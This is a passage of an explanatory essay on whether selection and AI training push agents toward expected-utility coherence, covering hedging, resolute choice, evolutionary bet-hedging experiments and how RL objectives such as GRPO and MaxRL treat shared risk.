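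| How the copies choose | What they do | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Naively | buy the toss, then pay to return to S | about 1.572 |
| With sophistication, no device on offer | always follow S | 1.6 |
| With sophistication, device on offer | pay 0.01 to be bound by the coin | about 1.609 |
| Resolutely | toss their own coins and obey them | about 1.619 |

*On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, pointed out that this is wrong on the usual definition, and the post now includes a correction. Another commenter described a series of offers that would take everything a sophisticated chooser has. This works only if the agent repeatedly fails to expect the next offer, and someone replied that repeated mistakes of that kind can ruin any agent.

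### Why selection favours keeping to the plan

In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences* (2024), the economists Philipp Sadowski and Todd Sarver work out which of Hammond's two properties evolution would preserve. They extend Robson's model by giving each individual a private signal before it chooses. In their example, the shared state is how well a new vaccine works, the independent risk is how a particular patient responds to it, and the signal is the patient's lab results. A plan specifies what to do after each possible signal.

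As in Robson's model, selection favours the plan with the highest long-run growth rate. Sadowski and Sarver then ask what happens if everyone with a certain signal departs from the plan while everyone else keeps to it. In simplified notation, the growth rate becomes

Σ p(s) ln [q(s) a(s) + b(s)],

where q(s) is the share of individuals that get the signal when the shared state is s, a(s) is their average output after the change, and b(s) is what all the others contribute to the population's average.

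Dynamic consistency follows almost immediately. The formula measures the same growth rate as before, so if a plan was best at the start, no departure from it can do better after the signal. Sadowski and Sarver don't find this surprising and put more weight on their finding that selection favours systematic violations of separability. The best choice after one signal depends on what individuals with other signals are doing, because the term b(s) is inside the logarithm.

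A hedging copy's private coin works as a signal of this kind, although it carries no information about the world. The copies whose coin comes up K make up 4/11 of the variant. If the others follow S, as planned, the growth factor is 1.619 if these copies follow K and 1.6 if they follow S. If the plan had been for the others to follow K, the growth factor would be 1.516 if these copies also followed K and about 1.605 if they followed S. So these copies should choose K in the first case and S in the second, which violates separability because their own options and odds are the same in both.

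Sadowski and Sarver's example uses a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains one black ball and two others, each red or yellow, and is equally likely to contain zero, one or two yellow balls. The urn has the same contents for everyone, but each individual draws separately and leaves one successor if it wins its bet and none if it loses.

A bet on black wins a third of the time, whatever the mix of red and yellow balls in the urn. A bet on red is just as good on average, but a variant that bets on red dies out the first time there are no red balls. Selection therefore favours black over red. It also favours a bet on "red or yellow", which always wins two thirds of the time, over a bet on "black or yellow", whose chance of winning depends on how many balls are yellow. Many people have these two preferences, which together violate independence.

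Now suppose each individual learns whether its ball is yellow before it bets. Those without a yellow ball must choose between black and red. If yellow balls win nothing, they should bet on black, for the same reason as before. If yellow balls always win, they should bet on red. Red wins most often when yellow balls are rare, so the two groups' results offset each other and the variant's output stays constant.

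Sadowski and Sarver attribute the violation of separability to an externality, in which the growth rate depends on how an individual's results correlate with those of others with the same genes. Some other theories preserve dynamic consistency by having agents update their beliefs in unusual ways that depend on their original plan. In Sadowski and Sarver's model, individuals' beliefs follow ordinary probability theory, and only the value of an option depends on the plan.

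Without shared risk, the conflict can disappear. *Adaptive Preferences* (Sadowski and Sarver, 2019) extends Robson's model with hidden actions, which are choices that an observer doesn't see. For example, a data set may record people's occupations but not how they adjust their housing to suit their jobs. With hidden actions, selection can favour pessimistic rank-dependent preferences, like those in Price and Jones's model, even if all the risk is independent. *Adaptive Preferences* proves that such preferences can satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability, provided individuals get their signal before they choose the hidden action.

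This is consistent with Hammond's result, which assumes that an agent judges a two-stage lottery only by its overall odds. With hidden actions, it also matters how much of the risk is resolved while the individual can still adapt. If the individual must choose the hidden action before the signal arrives, separability fails again.

### Is it rational to keep to the plan?

Gustafsson argues in his book that resolute choice is irrational however it is interpreted. If the agent follows its plan while preferring not to, it acts against its preferences without reason, because they should already cover everything it cares about. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, the agent escapes the money pump only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticise, which does little to defend them.

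A resolute agent might also become unable to depart from a plan after adopting it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since someone who has made a plan still seems able to break it. If an agent can bind itself, the decision tree should include doing so as a further option, and an exploiter can attach a cost to it. Finally, the agent might care about keeping to its plans. Gustafsson asks why it should, once the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply. He compares keeping to the plan at that point with refusing to write off a sunk cost.

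This last objection is much weaker against a hedging copy, because the reasons for its plan still apply after its coin lands. Even if the copy doesn't care about having made a plan, it should follow K because 7/11 of the other copies are following S in the same period and their results will combine with its own.

Gustafsson could accept this defence without giving up the independence axiom. In his framework, an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about. If a copy cares how its results combine with those of other copies, its outcomes include theirs. Its preferences over these larger outcomes can satisfy independence, as the variant's did when we treated the variant as the agent.

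For the coherence argument, however, it doesn't matter whether obeying the coin is rational, because selection acts on losses. A copy may obey its coin merely because its policy is to follow K if the coin comes up K, without reconsidering. The copy loses nothing by doing so, even if a philosopher might call it irrational. Nor can a trader charge it for binding itself, because it inherited the binding with the rest of its policy.

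### Do growth maximisers violate independence?

*On The Independence Axiom*, posted under the name Ihor, proposes abandoning expected utility theory altogether. Its main example of resolute choice comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters that judges a gamble by how fast wealth grows along a single long history. The resulting evaluation is logarithmic if each bet multiplies the investor's wealth and linear if gains and losses add up. Ihor concludes that the ranking of two gambles can depend on what they are combined with, contrary to independence.

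Several commenters disputed this. One argued that an investor who always maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth satisfies the axiom by construction and would behave in the same way, since such an investor is nearly indifferent to risk when bets are small relative to wealth. Ihor replied that the two investors differ when gains are additive, because the logarithmic investor remains somewhat cautious. The commenter answered that the difference is noticeable only when bets are large enough to threaten ruin, and that caution is better for growth in those cases. Another commenter said the post still needed an example in which the growth maximiser would stick to its original plan even though reassessing halfway through would favour a different action.

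The critics are right about a lone investor whose bets multiply wealth. Final wealth is the only outcome, and its logarithm is the utility function. The same is true of a variant that faces only shared risks. But a hedging copy is the case the second commenter asked for. Once its coin has come up K, a fresh comparison of the two policies favours S, while the plan that maximises growth requires K. Unlike the investor's result, the copy's is only one of many that go into the variant's total before we take the logarithm.

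Thornley also raised Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice in the comments. Ihor replied that a growth maximiser's preference concerns its whole trajectory and never changes, so it neither acts against its preferences nor revises them. That is a fair description of a hedging policy, but it again defines the preference over more than the results of one choice. Another commenter made a similar point about updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for every situation before it learns which situation it is in. Such an agent satisfies independence when it chooses between policies, though it may seem to violate the axiom at each step.

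The post also quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who has worked on updateless decision theory. He argues that every defence of utility theory he knows assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds in which their observations would have been different. He thinks this assumption is a mistake. Hedging departs much less from ordinary decision theory, because the copies whose coins came up S are in the same possible world as the others.

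### Incomplete preferences and the missing theorem

Thornley attacked the coherence argument more generally in *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He claims that no theorem proves that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Writers on AI often say that coherence theorems prove this, as Wentworth does in his description of them. Thornley notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies or exploitation, so it doesn't show that agents which violate its axioms lose anything.

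Money-pump arguments connect violations of the axioms with losses, but they need additional premises. For the weakest version of independence, the premises Gustafsson lists include separability, reasoning backwards from later choices, and the principle that rational preferences never force an agent to choose irrationally. Hammond's theorem has the same limitation. An agent can avoid its conclusion by giving up separability, and the resolute copies in the table do so without losing anything.

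Much of the debate about Thornley's claim concerns completeness rather than independence. Suppose an agent can't compare B with A or with A−, a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up with something worse than it started with. In his 2020 paper, Gustafsson doubted that such arguments could establish completeness, but in his later book he presents a money pump that he thinks does.

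The agent could protect itself with a simple policy of never accepting A− after turning down A. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson rejected a policy of this kind. He argued that when the agent can take A−, A is no longer available and nothing still available dominates A−, so the agent has no reason to rule it out. He says that this argument relies on separability, which he supports with a separate argument, and that the policy is a form of resolute choice that his book criticises.

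Separability is therefore the central issue in both debates, but shared risk is not a case of incompleteness, because agents that rank policies by growth rate can compare any two of them. The two violations also differ in what an agent gains. An agent with incomplete preferences can use its policy to avoid a loss, which at best makes it as hard to exploit as an expected-utility maximiser. A hedging variant does strictly better than one whose copies all prefer S to K and always act on that preference, even if nobody is there to exploit either variant.

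### The premises of the coherence argument

In these examples, selection removes waste, as the coherence argument's first premise requires. The naive copies fall behind the sophisticated ones, which fall behind the resolute ones.

The second premise fails for each copy and its own successors, as we saw earlier with the hedging variant. Money pumps don't support the premise either, because a trader can't use them to exploit resolute copies. Even if advanced AI avoids exploitation as reliably as proponents expect in Bales's version of the argument, it doesn't follow that each copy satisfies independence, because the exploitation argument for that axiom works only against copies that re-evaluate their plans.

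This also affects AI Impacts' more modest view that agents face some pressure towards coherence but aren't guaranteed to reach it. The naive copies could stop losing resources in two ways. If they stopped tossing coins and always followed S, they would satisfy independence in this choice, and their growth factor would rise from 1.572 to 1.6. If they kept tossing coins and obeyed the results, it would rise to 1.619. Selection could get stuck at 1.6 if no resolute variant ever appeared. Once one did, selection would favour it over copies that maximise expected utility over their own successors.

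One participant in the 2026 debate asked whether AI agents that follow the independence axiom would gain control of more resources over time in a free market with diverse agents. One reply was that the answer depends on the measure, because agents that maximise expected resources will do well if we count expected resources. Another suggested measure was the probability that the most powerful agents satisfy the axiom, which is closer to dominance in the sense used here. That probability depends on how far the agents share their risks and whether copies of one agent can hedge.

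Sadowski and Sarver suspect their results could extend to selection by imitation or by reallocation of resources, as in markets. They haven't shown this for shared risk, and their proofs cover only populations in which successful individuals leave more offspring, who inherit their behaviour.

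## What evolving organisms, simulations and people show

The results so far are mathematical. They don't show whether real populations evolve the policies they predict, or whether such evolution explains the puzzling choices that people and animals make under risk. The most informative kind of study would vary how far individuals share a risk while keeping each individual's odds the same, but few studies do this. Many of those cited in this debate concern only independent risk, or risk aversion in general.

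### A choice of nesting sites

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, model one of the simplest decisions that selection could act on. Each individual lives for one period, in which it chooses between two actions and then reproduces. It knows nothing about its surroundings and takes the first action with a probability that it inherited and passes on to its offspring. Selection determines which probability spreads.

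Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulate animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. The weather is sunny in 75% of generations and rainy in the rest. A nest in the valley produces three offspring when it is sunny and none when it rains, because the valley floods. A nest on the plateau produces three when it rains and none when it is sunny. The simulation starts with ten animals of each of five types, and all the animals of a type experience the same weather. The last column below gives the simulated numbers, and the growth factors follow from the long-run growth rate.

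| Chance of nesting in the valley | Growth factor, shared weather | Growth factor, separate weather for each animal | Simulated animals after 25 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 61,131 |
| 75% | 1.71 | 1.88 | 173,996,290 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 2.10 | 7,203,495 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

If each animal's weather were independent, selection would favour always nesting in the valley, which is also the best choice for a single animal. When all the animals share the same weather, the type that always nests in the valley dies out the first time it rains, and the type that nests there with probability equal to the chance of dry weather grows fastest.

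Here too, a short run can mislead. The type that always chose the valley had 13 sunny generations in a row, which has a chance of about 2%, and grew to almost 16 million members, over 500 times as many as the matching type. Rain wiped it out in the next generation. The matching type's final size was also partly due to luck. The types evidently drew their weather separately, and the matching type's growth from one generation to the next suggests that it had about three rainy generations, when six would be typical. With typical weather it would have ended with about 7 million members, still around ten times as many as the 90% type.

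Matching is exact here because a nest in the wrong place leaves no offspring. In general, selection favours randomising between actions A and B if the ratio of A's output to B's and the ratio of B's output to A's both average more than 1 across the shared states. The best share need not match the odds. For K it was 4/11, although K does well in 80% of periods.

Brennan and Lo derive ordinary risk aversion from the same model, where it arises for the same reason that policy K lost to S. They also offer the model as an explanation for why people guessing the tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time tend to guess heads about 75% of the time. This makes them right 62.5% of the time, whereas always guessing heads would make them right 75% of the time. Experimenters have seen such matching in thousands of people, and also in other primates, pigeons, fish, bees and ants.

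The model shows that shared risk could have produced this habit, but the habit is weak evidence that shared risk did produce it. Brennan and Lo also consider individuals whose choices correlate with what will succeed. They call this ability intelligence, and it may carry a biological disadvantage. Depending on the size of that disadvantage, matching can also evolve when risks are independent. The coin-guessing experiments don't vary whether people share a risk, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

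A population that doesn't randomise may still have adapted to shared risk. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) models individuals who inherit abilities as well as a probability of choosing each action. In its island example, weather and terrain both affect the success of farming and mining, and selection favours a balanced exposure to the two factors. Some types reach that balance by randomising between farming and mining, but a type whose farming already has the right balance can farm all the time.

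### Simulated gamblers

Risk aversion can also evolve when no risk is shared. *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013) simulates the evolution of gamblers whose risks are independent. Each agent inherits a number χ between 0 and 1 and gambles once in its life. It receives a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise, and this payoff determines its reproductive success. Every gamble has an expected payoff of 1, but an agent with χ = 1 takes no risk, while one with a small χ has a small chance of a large payoff.

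In populations of 100, χ averaged 0.69 across 1,000 runs after 950 generations. Without selection, it would have averaged 0.5. In populations of 5,000 or 10,000, the agents evolved little or no risk aversion. This fits Gillespie's formula for independent risk, in which the penalty for variance is σ²/N. A gamble with χ = 0.5 has a variance of 1, so the penalty is 1% of average output in a population of 100 and 0.01% in a population of 10,000.

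Hintze and colleagues checked the formula by adding one perfectly safe agent to a population of 50 riskier ones and counting how often its descendants took over in 100,000 runs. The results followed the shape the formula predicts, but the safe agent's advantage was only about half as large as predicted. In another simulation, 16,384 agents lived in 128 groups of 128, and some migrated between groups. Risk aversion evolved at every migration rate, so it depended on group size rather than total population size. Risk aversion evolved only when the gamble was a rare event with a large effect on an agent's success.

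Hintze and colleagues suggest that people became risk-averse because our ancestors lived in groups of about 150. Brennan and Lo attribute risk aversion to shared risk. We can't tell which explanation is right just from the fact that people dislike risk, and disliking risk is compatible with expected-utility maximisation.

A more recent simulation seems to have the opposite result. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, report that when many strategies competed, most winning strategies were risk-seeking. They generated 10,000 environments, each a series of 100 choices between two gambles. In the largest contests, 1,000 strategies with randomly drawn attitudes to rewards and probabilities competed in each environment.

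An agent's reproductive success in this study's simulation is the expected reward of its choices. Luck never affects it, so the study tests neither shared nor independent risk. A strategy gains only by choosing the gamble with the higher expected reward more reliably. The agents choose with some randomness and make fewer mistakes when the values they assign to the two gambles are further apart.

The label "risk-seeking" is also misleading for the strategy that did best overall. That strategy raises rewards to the power of 1.88, which on its own would make an agent seek risk. But it also underweights probabilities, in effect raising them to a power of about 1.86. It therefore values a gamble at roughly (reward × probability)^1.87, which ranks gambles almost exactly as their expected rewards do. Its advantage is that it spaces the values further apart. Two gambles with expected rewards of 30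 and 31 differ in value by 1 for a risk-neutral agent and by about 37 for the winning strategy, so the winning strategy almost never confuses them. Wu and Pulcu attribute its success to tracking differences in expected value more precisely. They also found that the winners' appetite for risk tended to rise with the number of competitors, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.40).

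### Bacteria, mould and rats

Laboratory evolution gives better evidence about hedging, because experimenters control the environment and can watch the population change. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging* (2009), Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues grew 12 lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternately in shaken and still flasks. At the end of each round they kept only bacteria whose colonies looked different from those of the round before. A type that always produced the same kind of colony could not survive this rule, which applied to all its members at once.

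At first, new colony types arose by mutation each time. But in two of the 12 lines, a type evolved whose cells switch rapidly and at random between two forms, so some always suited the next round. One of these types had nine mutations. The last mutation was enough to cause the switching, but switching was an advantage only because of the earlier eight. So hedging evolved from scratch, although under an unusually harsh rule.

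Jeffrey Graham, Myron Smith and Andrew Simons (2014) tested the quantitative prediction in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*. *Neurospora* is a bread mould whose spores can either germinate or stay dormant, like the seeds in Cohen's model. The mould evolved under five regimes that differed in the frequency of unpredictable "bad years", in which dormancy was the better choice. If selection favoured the highest average success, no spores should have been dormant where bad years were rarer than good ones. Instead, the dormant fraction evolved in proportion to the frequency of bad years, rising in some populations and falling in others. The nesting example showed the same kind of matching.

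Both experiments confirm the theory's predictions for shared risk. Neither tested the contrast with independent risk, because neither included a population whose members faced the same odds independently.

*Economic Choice Theory* (1995), by John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and Leonard Green, describes experiments in which rats chose between gambles for food or water. The rats violated independence in much the same way as people do in Allais's puzzle. Their preference between two gambles could change when the chance of winning each was cut in the same proportion.

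These experiments test the axiom itself, but the two levers a rat chooses between don't differ in how much of the risk is shared, and that difference is what produces an Allais reversal in Okasha's model. Rats may have evolved to treat particular odds as a sign of shared risk and misapply this rule in the laboratory, but the reversals are no evidence for this, since any theory with the right probability weights would also predict them.

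### People who share a draw

An experiment by Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino, described in Robson and Robalino's survey, comes closest to the ideal comparison. Each participant stacks up to 50 boxes on a screen, and a laser then fires at a random height. The participant earns a fixed amount per box if the laser misses the stack and nothing if it hits. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes. Participants who played alone stacked 19.5 on average, which is an ordinary degree of risk aversion.

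Each participant also played one of three social versions, which left their own odds unchanged for any given stack:

- In the first, the participant's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and one laser fired at all 31 stacks.
- In the second, participants saw the stacks that 30 others had chosen and set only their own. The same laser again fired at everyone.
- In the third, the participant's stack hung from the ceiling while the others stood on the floor, so that a shot which spared the others was more likely to hit the participant.

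An expected-utility maximiser who cares only about their own payoff would build the same stack in every version. But participants took less risk in the first two versions than when they played alone. In the third they took slightly more, though that difference was not statistically significant.

The second and third versions help to rule out other explanations. Participants in the first might have been careful because they were deciding for other people, but in the second their choices affected nobody else. They might still have imitated the stacks they saw. Imitation is plausible because *Evolutionarily Optimal Risk Aversion* (2026) reports an experiment in which people revised their choices between safer and riskier lotteries after learning what others had chosen, although that experiment concerns risk aversion in general and does not vary whether a risk is shared. In the third version,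 however, participants also saw the others' stacks, and the extra caution disappeared.

The result also bears on the dispute about continuous time. Oprea and Robalino prove that people should dislike correlation between their own consumption and other people's if selection penalises shared risk in offspring, as in Robson's model. People should be indifferent to this correlation if selection treats shared and individual risk alike, as it does for environmental variation in Robatto and Szentes's model. The participants' behaviour fits the prediction from Robson's model better.

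However, the effect is small. Robson and Robalino express risk attitudes as the exponent r in the utility function x^r, where a lower r means more caution. On average, r was 0.738 for people who played alone, and it fell by 0.0118 in the first social version. For someone with that average exponent, this lowers the best stack by about a fifth of a box. They report that the change is statistically significant and compare it to the usual difference in risk aversion between men and women, but their summary does not give the number of participants.

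The laboratory setting also differs greatly from the model. A risk that 31 people share has almost no effect on the growth of a large population, so the theory gives no direct reason to avoid it. Robson and Robalino suggest that people may have evolved a rule of thumb against correlated risks that they also apply in small groups. People could equally have learned during their lives to care how they do compared with those around them. Because the experiment measures only an attitude to shared risk, we can't use it to determine whether selection produced that attitude.

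*Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity* (Robson and Orr, 2021) applies the theory to the equity premium puzzle. People invest far less in the stock market than their risk aversion in other settings would suggest. A market crash hits many investors at once, so a special aversion to shared risk could explain their reluctance. The paper does not test this explanation while holding investors' own odds constant.

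The link from shared variation to hedging is therefore well supported, most strongly by the bacteria and the mould. Much less evidence supports the idea that the violations of independence seen in people and rats evolved because of shared risk. The laser experiment found the predicted difference in attitude, but nobody has shown that this difference is inherited, or that it explains choices like those in Allais's puzzle.

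## Selection of policies by AI training

In the models discussed so far, a policy spreads because the agents that follow it leave more copies. Most AI training instead adjusts the weights of a single model, and a behaviour spreads by becoming more probable. Whether training penalises shared risk depends on the rule that turns scores into weight adjustments. The standard rule ignores shared risk, but several training methods from 2025 and 2026 apply something close to the logarithm in the growth criterion.

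### Expected reward

In reinforcement learning, the score for an action is its reward. The basic method for adjusting a policy directly, REINFORCE, comes from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, trace it to an identity from calculus:

∇E[R] = E[R(a) × ∇ ln π(a)].

Here π(a) is the probability that the model takes action a, R(a) is the reward for it, and ∇ is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. An algorithm can therefore sample an action and shift the weights to make that action more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward. On average, these shifts point in the direction that raises expected reward. Policy-gradient methods are built on this identity.

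With shared risk, expected reward is an average over the shared states of an average over each attempt's own luck. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) writes the usual objective for training language models on checkable problems in the same form, as an average over problems of an average over responses. Because the objective doesn't take a logarithm of the inner average, the two averages combine into one, and expected reward depends only on the overall odds of each outcome.

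Suppose the reward in the running example is the number of successors. Training favours the highest expected number of successors, so it moves the model towards K rather than S or the hedging mixture. All three violations disappear because the reward serves as the utility function. If all attempts in a training batch share one draw, the update becomes noisier, but its average direction stays the same.

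### Multiplying by the score or by its exponential

The same contrast appears when a developer trains a population of variants. Suppose each variant has a weight, such as its share of the computing budget, which the developer updates after every period. Let r(s) be a variant's average score in a period whose shared state is s.

One possible rule multiplies each weight by r(s), which gives the growth criterion again. Another multiplies each weight by e^(ηr(s)), where η is a fixed step size. The logarithm of the weight then grows by ηr(s) each period instead of ln r(s), so the variant with the highest average score takes over.

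| Variant | Growth factor if weights multiply by the score | Average score, which decides if weights multiply by its exponential |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Hedging mixture | 1.619 | 1.636 |
| S | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Improved K | 1.576 | 1.75 |
| K | 1.516 | 1.7 |

Policy gradients behave like the exponential rule. When a model chooses between K and S, each small update changes the log odds in proportion to the difference between their rewards, times a factor that depends on the current probabilities. Rewards from different periods therefore add up instead of multiplying.

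However, the exponential has to apply to the variant's average score. If each copy leaves e^(ηr) successors according to its own score r, the copies' numbers of successors are averaged before the logarithm is taken, and hedging can again be an advantage. With a step size η of 1, the best variant has about 79% of its copies follow K. When η is below about 0.48, the best variant always follows K, because the exponential is nearly linear for small steps.

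Population-based training trains several models side by side and periodically replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Evolutionary search does much the same with programs, prompts or sets of weights. How either procedure treats shared risk depends on its settings.

Many such procedures use only the ranking of the scores. Suppose each selection step doubles the odds of whichever of two variants scored higher. K scores higher than S in 80% of periods, so K takes over. It would still take over if it scored only 0.01 in bad periods, since the rule ignores how far apart the scores are. K would even displace I, which scores 1.7 in every period.

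Longer evaluations also favour K. If each score averages two separate shared draws, K's growth factor under the multiplying rule rises from 1.516 to about 1.63, above that of S. With three or more draws per score, K also beats every mixture of K and S. A developer who tests each variant in many different conditions before selecting therefore removes most of the penalty for shared risk, even if the update is multiplicative.

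### A logarithm between two averages

Developers often train language models on mathematics or programming problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p(x) be the model's chance of solving task x in one try. Many training objectives then have the form

average over tasks of f(p(x)),

where f is some increasing function. The task plays the part of the shared state, because all the tries at a task face the same problem. Sampling plays the part of independent risk, because each try uses its own random numbers. If f(p) = p, the objective is expected reward. If f(p) = ln p, it is the growth criterion, with one successor for a correct answer and none for a wrong one.

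Suppose there are two equally common types of task, which the model can't tell apart. Method X succeeds with probability 0.9 on the first type and 0.1 on the second, and method Y does the reverse. A model that uses X with probability a, and Y otherwise, has a success rate of 0.1 + 0.8a on the first type and 0.9 − 0.8a on the second. These average 0.5 whatever a is, so maximising expected reward doesn't favour any particular mix.

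The logarithmic objective favours an even mix. Always using X gives success rates of 0.9 on one type and 0.1 on the other, which scores the same as a steady rate of 0.3, their geometric mean. An even mix succeeds half the time on both types, so it scores the same as a steady rate of 0.5. The model hedges between the methods for the same reason that a variant hedges between S and K.

An objective that counts a task as solved if either of two tries succeeds also favours the mix. A model that always uses X solves 59% of tasks in two tries, because its second try usually fails on the tasks where its first one did. A model that picks a method afresh for each try solves 75%. Using X once and Y once would solve 91%, but independent samples from one policy can't guarantee that split.

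For a single try, every mix gives the same lottery, a 50% chance of a correct answer, so no utility function over the result of one try can rank the even mix above the others. A utility function over the results of two tries can do so if it assigns 1 when at least one try succeeds and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.75 for the even mix and 0.59 for X alone.

The logarithm also has a utility function at the level of the group. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the expansion

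ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

in which (1 − p)^k is the chance that the first k tries all fail. Imagine that the model keeps trying until it succeeds, and that the first failure costs 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. The expected total cost is then exactly −ln p. So the whole series of tries maximises an expected utility, although no single try does. This is the same relation as the one between a variant and its copies.

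The choice of f matters only when doing better on one task means doing worse on another. As Davis and Recht point out, every increasing f gives the same problem if there is only one question. The choice also makes no difference for a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly, since doing so is best under every increasing f. In the example, a model that could distinguish the two types would do best under any increasing f by using the better method on each, and would succeed 90% of the time. Hedging makes sense only because the model can't distinguish them.

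### What current methods optimise

Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms for training language models have this form. Each algorithm samples several answers to a question, marks them right or wrong, assigns each a weight and adjusts the model accordingly. The weights determine f, so changing them can alter what the training optimises, even though designers usually justify them as a way to reduce noise.

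For example, one method samples several answers to each question, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. If the algorithm divides the update for each question by the number of answers sampled, f(p) = p and the method maximises expected reward. If it divides by the number of correct answers, every question the model solves at least once has the same total influence, and f is close to ln p, getting closer as the number of samples grows. The slope of ln p is 1/p, so progress on a question counts in inverse proportion to the model's current success rate on it. McNamara's criterion similarly divides by the population's average output in each state.

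Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for training models to reason, by contrast subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the idealised case of large groups, f therefore has slope 1/√(p(1 − p)), which makes it 2 arcsin √p.

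This function rises less and less steeply up to p = 0.5 and more and more steeply after that, so GRPO's attitude to shared risk depends on how hard the tasks are. The table gives the steady success rate that scores the same as always using X under each objective. The objective favours mixing if this rate is below the even mix's success rate, and committing to one method if it is above. The harder version halves every success rate in the original example, and the easier version halves every failure rate.

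| | Original: X succeeds with 0.9 or 0.1 | Harder: 0.45 or 0.05 | Easier: 0.95 or 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of X and Y | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| X under expected reward | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| X under GRPO, idealised | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| X under success in two tries | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| X under the logarithm | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

GRPO favours hedging on the harder tasks and gambling on the easier ones. In the original example it is indifferent between all mixes, because the two success rates always add up to 1 and the rise in one exactly offsets the fall in the other. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also notes that GRPO gives extra weight to very easy tasks. It conjectures that this may help explain why GRPO-trained models often produce less varied answers and so benefit less from extra tries.

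Other methods reward success within a group of tries directly. Researchers call the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries pass@k. According to *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), training on it maximises the expected best reward in a set of samples instead of the average reward, which keeps the model's output diverse. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the formulas for Pass@k Training, a version by Chen and colleagues from 2025. If N_neg of N sampled answers are wrong, a random choice of k of them includes a correct one with probability

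1 − C(N_neg, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers out of eight and k = 2, this is 13/28, or about 46%. The method then divides by a standard deviation, as GRPO does. In the idealised case, this makes f proportional to arcsin √(pass@k). For k of 2 or more, that function rises ever less steeply over its whole range, so the preference for gambling on easy tasks disappears.

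*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces MaxRL, a method that targets the logarithm. MaxRL divides by the number of correct answers, and the paper proves that with N tries its average update exactly follows the first N terms of the series for ln p. More tries therefore bring the objective closer to the logarithm, whereas with REINFORCE they only reduce the noise. *RL2ML* (2026) constructs other objectives between expected reward and the logarithm that preserve this exact match. For a task the model solves in 1% of tries, the weight on further progress is 1 under expected reward, about 10 under GRPO, about 15 under MaxRL with 16 tries and 100 under the full logarithm.

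The MaxRL experiments included training two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in single-try accuracy. Compared with the untrained models, MaxRL also improved success over many tries in seven of eight cases, while GRPO reduced it. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL-trained models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples. During training, GRPO and another standard method pushed success rates on individual problems towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread out.

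These results fit the theory, since an objective that rewards mixing should preserve variety. But they don't isolate the effect of hedging, because the logarithm also directs more of the training towards hard problems. That could improve results even if the model could tell apart every kind of task it faced. Davis and Recht, writing before these experiments, saw no reason to prefer any f over plain expected reward and expected the best choice to vary with the task.

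The biological result therefore applies only partly to training. Reinforcement learning does not require a penalty for shared risk, and the standard objective has none. But developers who train on the logarithm or on pass@k reward policies that violate independence when each try is considered alone. They do this because they want groups of tries to succeed, so the resulting model is no less optimised than one trained on expected reward.

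### Agents that can run out of resources

An agent may also become cautious because a loss could end its work. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards. An agent has to stop when its budget reaches zero. It can't lose more than it has, so a reward of R counts as max(−b, R) when the budget is b. The agent maximises the expected sum of these limited rewards over a fixed number of steps.

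The agent's attitude to risk then depends on its budget and the time left. With a large enough budget, it picks the action with the highest expected reward. With a small budget and many steps ahead, it tends to choose the action most likely to let it continue, since it would lose all later rewards if it stopped. With a small budget near the end, it takes risks, because others bear most of any loss.

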